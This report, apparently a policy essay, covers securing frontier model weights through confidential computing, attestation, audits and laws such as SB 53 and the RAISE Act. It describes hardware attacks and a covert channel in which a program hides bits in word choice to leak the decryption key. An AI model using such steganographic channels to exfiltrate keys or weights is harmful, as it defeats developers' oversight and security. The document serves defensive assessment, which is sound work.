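- **False microcode.** EntrySign let an attacker load altered versions of the low-level code that controls the CPU.
- **Start-up errors.** RMPocalypse and Fabricked interfere with the hardware while it is setting up memory isolation.

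An attacker who used any of these to gain control of the CVM could expose weights on their way to a GPU. Gu and colleagues list published flaws in Intel TDX too, so changing supplier doesn't remove the problem.

For flaws that a patch can fix, the developer should install the new firmware and stop releasing keys to the old version. Updating a fleet of 1,250 servers takes 25 days if engineers can safely update 50 a day. If the developer stopped releasing those keys immediately, any server that restarted before its update would be unable to load the model, but waiting until every server was updated would leave the flaw open for the full 25 days. For its most dangerous model, a developer could keep enough spare servers to update the servers that run it first.

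Other attacks target the connection between the verifier and the TEE. Sakurai describes a relay attack in which an attacker reuses information from a genuine attestation in a separate connection and reads the traffic on both. The attack works on protocols that tie the attestation only to a random challenge. The key-release procedure described earlier is safer because the attestation report contains the loader's public key, which the KMS uses to encrypt the data key. An attacker who relays the messages gets only ciphertext, unless the private key has leaked.

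### Flaws in GPUs and leaks through timing

Researchers have also attacked NVIDIA's GPUs directly. Gu and colleagues cite work on injecting code through memory errors, spying through shared caches, weak separation between parts of a divided GPU, and electromagnetic signals. In these attacks, the attacker typically shares a GPU with the victim or can otherwise use it directly. A developer can avoid most of that risk by giving each GPU to a single CVM and never letting customers run their own code on it, but an intruder who had already broken into the CVM could still try these attacks.

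Most of the GPU's firmware is closed, so a developer depends on NVIDIA to find and fix any flaw in the memory firewall. Once NVIDIA has fixed a flaw, the developer can reject the old firmware version.

Timing leaks are a smaller danger to weights. Jain and colleagues note that attacks based on congestion in shared connections reveal coarse facts, such as a model's size or architecture. Gu and colleagues found unencrypted queue information between the CPU and GPU, but it is similarly limited. Such facts can still be trade secrets. Timing leaks can be much more serious when they expose a cryptographic key, which is short enough to leak quickly.

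### CloakLM and the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM, the weight-shuffling software that Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant for cases where an attacker has already obtained raw bytes from the GPU or the bus. The attacker might control a neighbouring server, another GPU on the same network, or a probe inside the machine. Jain and colleagues assume that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, so CloakLM can't replace confidential computing, which treats them as untrusted.

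CloakLM fills the bus with harmless traffic, loads the model's layers in random order, and scatters the weights across physical memory. On an ordinary system, 91% of Llama 3.1's memory ranges occupied neighbouring physical pages, compared with 2% with CloakLM.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two known attacks, using L40S GPUs. In the first, they copied the GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. Memory pages are two megabytes each, so 64 megabytes fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

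That number overstates the protection if an attacker can use the pages' contents to work out which ones belong together. Jain and colleagues tried arrangements without using such clues, so their result shows that a known method fails but doesn't rule out others.

The second test is weaker evidence because the researchers recorded transfers in software and replayed them instead of tapping a real bus, and because the stolen model was a small classifier with two possible answers. Shuffling cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing. Nobody has yet shown the same result for a large language model and a physical tap.

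The extra bus traffic only delays copying. It lengthened the copying of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, and at that rate a terabyte would still take less than three hours. The traffic also adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or 18 minutes for a terabyte over one connection. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown once the model was running.

CloakLM's overhead is low enough to make it worth considering on chips without confidential computing. On a protected GPU, it could reduce the damage from a firewall failure, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

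### Copying ciphertext now and decrypting it later

A thief who can't decrypt stolen weights today can keep them and wait for a better method or a leaked key. Encrypted copies therefore need protection too, especially at customers' sites, where the customer can keep the files after the contract ends.

The data key encrypts the weights with AES, which cryptographers generally expect to withstand quantum computers when the key is 32 bytes long. The public-key encryption that carries the data key to the loader may be weaker. Someone who recorded that exchange and kept the encrypted weights could break the exchange years later, recover the data key and decrypt the whole model.

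An attacker who broke the attestation signature method could forge new reports until the KMS stopped accepting that method, but couldn't use the break to decrypt old recordings. The developer can change the loader's public-key encryption in software, but depends on the chip maker to change the signature method. AMD's attestation keys, for example, use ECDSA, which a large quantum computer could break.

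NIST has already published standards for public-key encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, so a developer can start replacing weaker methods now. It should list every cryptographic algorithm that protects the weights between storage and the accelerators, and work out how quickly it could replace each one. The loader's key exchange should come first, because traffic recorded before the change stays vulnerable afterwards. The developer should also consider how long the weights need to stay secret, since knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon could be just as dangerous in ten years, even if the model has little commercial value by then.

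### Theft that leaves the TEE intact

An attacker can also get approved code to leak the weights. Besides the composition attacks described earlier, a malicious program could hide information in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two equally suitable words to signal a 0 or a 1. At one hidden bit per token and 10,000 tokens a second, an attacker would need about 25 years to collect a terabyte of weights.

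But the data key is only 256 bits long, so the same program could leak it in a single answer of 256 tokens. A thief who already had the encrypted weights could then decrypt all of them. No practical limit on outgoing data would stop such a small leak. The loader should therefore erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the model, and the code that writes answers should never have access to the key.

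An insider who can sign code without anyone else's approval can sign a program that copies the weights out, and the hardware will correctly attest to it. Requiring a second approval and an independent build makes this harder. A permanent public record of approved measurements would make a secret release easier to discover, though perhaps only after the theft.

Copies of the weights outside the TEE are often easier to steal than the copy inside it. Jain and colleagues note that developers copy a finished model to many clusters, often on other companies' hardware, and that one unprotected machine in a group breaks the chain of protection. Before paying for confidential computing on its public service, a developer should check whether researchers, test systems or backups still have plaintext weights. If they do, securing or deleting those copies will probably prevent more theft for the same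 money.

Someone can imitate a model by training another model on its answers, without stealing any weights. Limits on outgoing data based on the size of the weights do little to prevent this. If an imitator needed a billion tokens, or about four gigabytes of text, a connection capped at 100 kilobytes a second could deliver them in about 11 hours. The imitation would usually be weaker than the original, but it might still have the dangerous skill the developer wanted to contain. Limits on each customer's use and checks for coordinated accounts are more useful here than any feature of the chip.

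## Checking a developer's claim

A developer could truthfully announce that its best model runs under confidential computing while an unencrypted copy sits on a test server, or while one administrator can change the key policy without anyone else's approval. An assessor, who might work for a customer, an audit firm or a government, can find such gaps by asking for details.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who could see it |
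|---|---|---|
| Which models and copies does the claim cover? | An inventory of every copy, including checkpoints, compressed versions and backups, checked against storage scans | An auditor under a confidentiality agreement |
| On which chips? | Attestations from the CPU and the accelerator in each type of server, showing mode and firmware | An auditor, and customers if the service sends them attestations |
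| Against which attackers? | A written threat model covering cloud staff, people who can open a server, and states | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Who holds the keys? | The key-release policy, the names of everyone who can edit it, and the log of decryptions | An auditor, and the cloud provider if it runs the key management service (KMS) |
| Who can sign code? | Approval records for recent releases, and an independent build that produces the same measurement | An auditor, and anyone if the source code is public |
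| What happens when attestation fails? | A live test with dummy weights, and records of past failures and overrides | An auditor who attends the test |
| Who outside the company has tested it? | The full test report, with its scope, method, date and unresolved findings | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |

It helps to establish first which attackers the developer claims to protect against, because that determines how strong the other answers need to be. Under RAND's scheme, a developer that claims protection only against criminals doesn't need a trusted execution environment (TEE). One that claims SL4 has to explain how its TEEs resist someone who can open the server.

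An assessor can test the inventory against the KMS log. Suppose a developer serves a model on 1,000 servers that all restarted last month, and each server must fetch the key when it starts. The log should show at least 1,000 key releases with valid attestations. If it shows releases to only 940 servers, the other 60 got the weights some other way.

The assessor can also check the log for failed attestations. Firmware updates change measurements, so some devices in a large fleet should occasionally fail attestation for innocent reasons. A year without failures suggests that the check is too loose or that engineers are bypassing it. The assessor should ask who can override a refusal during an outage and how often they have done so.

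A reader can't answer any of these questions from general security certificates. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic lists four certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, and says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the early design of its controls. That is evidence of a serious security programme, but it doesn't show whether a host can read an accelerator's memory.

### What attestation proves to outsiders

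Whoever sends an attestation challenge and knows which measurements to accept learns that a particular machine has just reported running a particular program. People who only read about the exchange in a company's blog post have to take the company's word that it happened.

Publishing the signed report would help a little. A reader could check the manufacturer's signature, but couldn't tell whether the report was current, because somebody else chose the challenge. The reader also couldn't tell what the program does from the measurement, which would be just a string of characters.

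Outsiders can rely on attestation only if the developer publishes the source code, the approved measurements and a reproducible build, and lets them send their own challenges. Reproducible builds are still unusual (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*), so some companies use a trusted build service that signs a record of what it compiled.

Even a fully public attestation can rest on incomplete measurements. Gloria Z describes an audit of Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this danger. If a program reads a setting from a file that the hardware didn't measure, someone can change the program's behaviour without changing the measurement. A setting that turned on detailed logging, for example, might expose weights. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every setting and file that can affect the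 program, and check that the measurement covers each one.

The measurement may not identify the model. A generic loader has the same measurement whichever weights it decrypts, so the attestation report must also include a hash of the model's files to support a claim about a named model.

An attestation also can't rule out other copies of the model. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second confidential virtual machine without the promised safeguards, and the first would still pass every check. Gloria Z is writing about monitoring AI under international agreements, but the same gap affects weight security, because valid attestations don't reveal a forgotten backup of the weights.

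A developer that wants to keep its code secret can let an auditor read the source, build the program and publish the resulting measurement with a signed opinion. The public then has to trust the auditor, rather than the developer, about what the measured program does.

### What NCC Group established about AWS

AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review its Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of NCC Group's report, assessed seven claims, including that AWS employees have no way to log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customers' content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. They found no design gap that would undermine any of the seven claims.

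The reviewers relied mainly on interviews with Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and on internal documents that they could read only on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation of specific components in depth. They wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that AWS had built what it described.

| Statement about AWS | Support from the review |
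|---|---|
| The design gives staff no way to log in to a host | Strong, for the design as AWS presented it |
| Administrative commands cannot read customers' content | Strong, with the same limit |
| AWS built the system as designed | None |
| The Nitro hypervisor has no flaw that exposes memory | None; out of scope |
| A technician cannot read memory by opening a server | None; out of scope |
| An accelerator blocks its host from reading the weights | None; not among the claims |

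This is still useful evidence, because customers would struggle to find out any other way whether the design has a hidden emergency login. AWS showed the design to experts who could have found one, and they concluded that there was none.

But AWS's own announcement goes further than the review. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice-president Liguori accurately quotes the review's finding as one about design, and also writes that no system or person has any mechanism to read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. The reviewers couldn't have confirmed a statement that broad, since they examined neither the hypervisor nor physical security.

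The design uses quotas to limit how many machines an AWS operator can affect in a given period, so the reviewers compared the impact of a malicious insider to that of a small hardware failure. This strength also matters less for model weights, because a single server may hold the whole model.

According to its *Reports*, NCC Group has since reviewed Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's WhatsApp summaries, so developers can commission this kind of review. To check a claim about weights, the auditor should also test the key policy, try to read accelerator memory from the host, and examine the physical site.

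### What laws and voluntary commitments require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), covered developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would also have required annual outside audits from 2030.

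The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words about weights. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

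Neither law mentions confidential computing, but New York's requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that promises in its framework to decrypt weights only inside attested hardware would therefore violate the law by breaking that promise. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Legal enforcement makes specific promises more valuable to the public but riskier for the company, which may encourage vague wording. The risk is modest, though, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

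The RAISE Act also leaves gaps in what outsiders will learn. Developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity, though they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death, injury or one of the other listed harms. A developer could therefore discover that a spy had copied its model and have no duty under the act to report it. The act does not define "unreleased" either. The natural reading includes a model that customers can use but not download, though an assessor should ask whether the developer reads it that way.

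The safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists confidential computing, where appropriate, among the measures for protecting unreleased weights in use. It refers to hardware-based, attested TEEs. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objective. An assessor can therefore ask any signatory whether it uses confidential computing and, if not, what it uses instead.

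Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

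Such a review could expose weak reasoning about weight security, but it doesn't test the hardware. Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies in AI models, which is a different skill from attacking a key server. Anthropic can divide a report among specialists, so an assessor should ask whether a hardware security expert read the relevant part. The policy lets reviewers read the report and ask follow-up questions, but does not provide for access to servers. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

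Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, because the law and the policy define some terms differently. Someone checking Anthropic's legal duties would need to read those documents as well as the policy.

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, developers have promised to use outside auditors. An auditor might examine key policies and attestation logs, or might only confirm that a company has the required internal teams. The terms of each audit will determine how useful it is as evidence that weights are protected.

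Official checklists offer auditors little on accelerators because of the gap in NIST's guidance mentioned earlier. elsiejang1 attributes the gap to timing, since the latest update available at the time was from February 2023, five months before NVIDIA opened early access to confidential computing on the H100. For now, auditors have to assemble their own checklists from RAND's conditions, the SL5 Task Force's draft and the chip makers' documents, and two auditors could reasonably choose different tests.

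### Does ASL-3 cover insiders at a cloud provider?

A 2025 exchange on an online forum shows how hard it is to judge a developer's claim without such evidence. Anthropic had said that its ASL-3 security would protect against corporate espionage teams, among others. One participant argued that Anthropic could not be keeping that promise because Claude ran in Amazon's ordinary data centres, where a senior Amazon executive who wanted the weights could go to a server and tamper with the hardware or read the weights from the memory bus.

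The critic also said that Anthropic's paper on confidential inference listed protections that cloud providers still lacked. One or two Anthropic employees, who weren't fully informed, had given the critic no sign that they thought the company could stop senior insiders at its providers. The critic offered two-to-one odds that an independent expert would agree.

A second participant replied that customers routinely use clouds they can't fully verify and rely on other controls to reduce the risk, and that the critic had not shown those controls were inadequate. This participant believed the weights ran inside a locked-down TEE, with keys released only as needed, in buildings already designed to limit what insiders can do. The participant added that Amazon runs computing for the US government's top-secret work, so it presumably knows how to guard against its own staff. The critic answered that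 the secret facilities might well be secure, but that Claude ran in the normal ones.

The critic had the stronger technical argument. The ASL-3 report doesn't mention a TEE, and even if one was used, the memory-tapping attacks published in autumn 2025 show that a commercial CPU TEE might not stop someone with unrestricted access to the server. The second participant was right that theft isn't necessarily likely just because it's possible. An executive would probably need help from technicians, would have to avoid leaving records, and would put a very valuable contract at risk.

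Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how the company classifies the executive. ASL-3 covers corporate spies but not "sophisticated insiders" with access to the weights, and Anthropic doesn't say whether that group includes a provider's staff. Its description of physical attacks includes office break-ins and coercion of employees, but not someone opening a server at a partner's data centre.

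Anthropic could settle the question of scope by publishing one sentence. Settling the technical question would require attestations from each provider's servers, the policy governing the keys, and an independent test of whether a small group of a provider's staff could reach a server unnoticed.

Estimates of the industry's overall security cannot replace that evidence. In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier laboratories around the end of SL2 and on their way to a solid SL3. Thiergart thought that a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that some others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and deals with these companies, so the estimate is informed. But Thiergart presented it as a personal judgement, noting that no public source gives the answer, and it is now 18 months old. If it was right, most laboratories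 were then below the level at which RAND first asks for confidential computing.

### Testing one sentence

Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework, "We use confidential computing to protect the weights of our most capable models on supported hardware."

The developer could keep this commitment while leaving most copies of its models exposed. "Our most capable models" might mean one model or five, and might exclude a slightly smaller version that is nearly as dangerous. The developer hasn't said whether the protection extends to checkpoints and research copies. "Supported hardware" lets the developer run the same model on unprotected chips elsewhere, and a TEE on the CPU alone would arguably make the claim true. The developer also doesn't say which attackers the protection is meant to stop, who holds the keys, who signs the code, whether anyone outside the company has tested it,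 or what happens to a server that fails attestation.

After an assessor had put the seven questions to it, the developer might write this instead:

> From 1 March 2027, we will decrypt Model X's weights for customer use only on eight-GPU Blackwell servers whose CPUs and GPUs have all passed attestation. This does not cover training or our research cluster. We designed it to stop our cloud providers' administrators, but not someone who can open a server. Our own key management service (KMS) will not release the decryption key to any server that fails attestation, with no override. Two employees must approve every change to the key policy or the approved code. An outside firm will test these controls each year, and we will publish its full report.

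An auditor could check every part of this version, and customers could check the attestations themselves if the developer published its measurements and code. New York could penalize the developer for failing to do any part of it. The developer also discloses that the design won't stop someone who can open a server, which the first version left out. The design therefore doesn't meet RAND's conditions for SL4.
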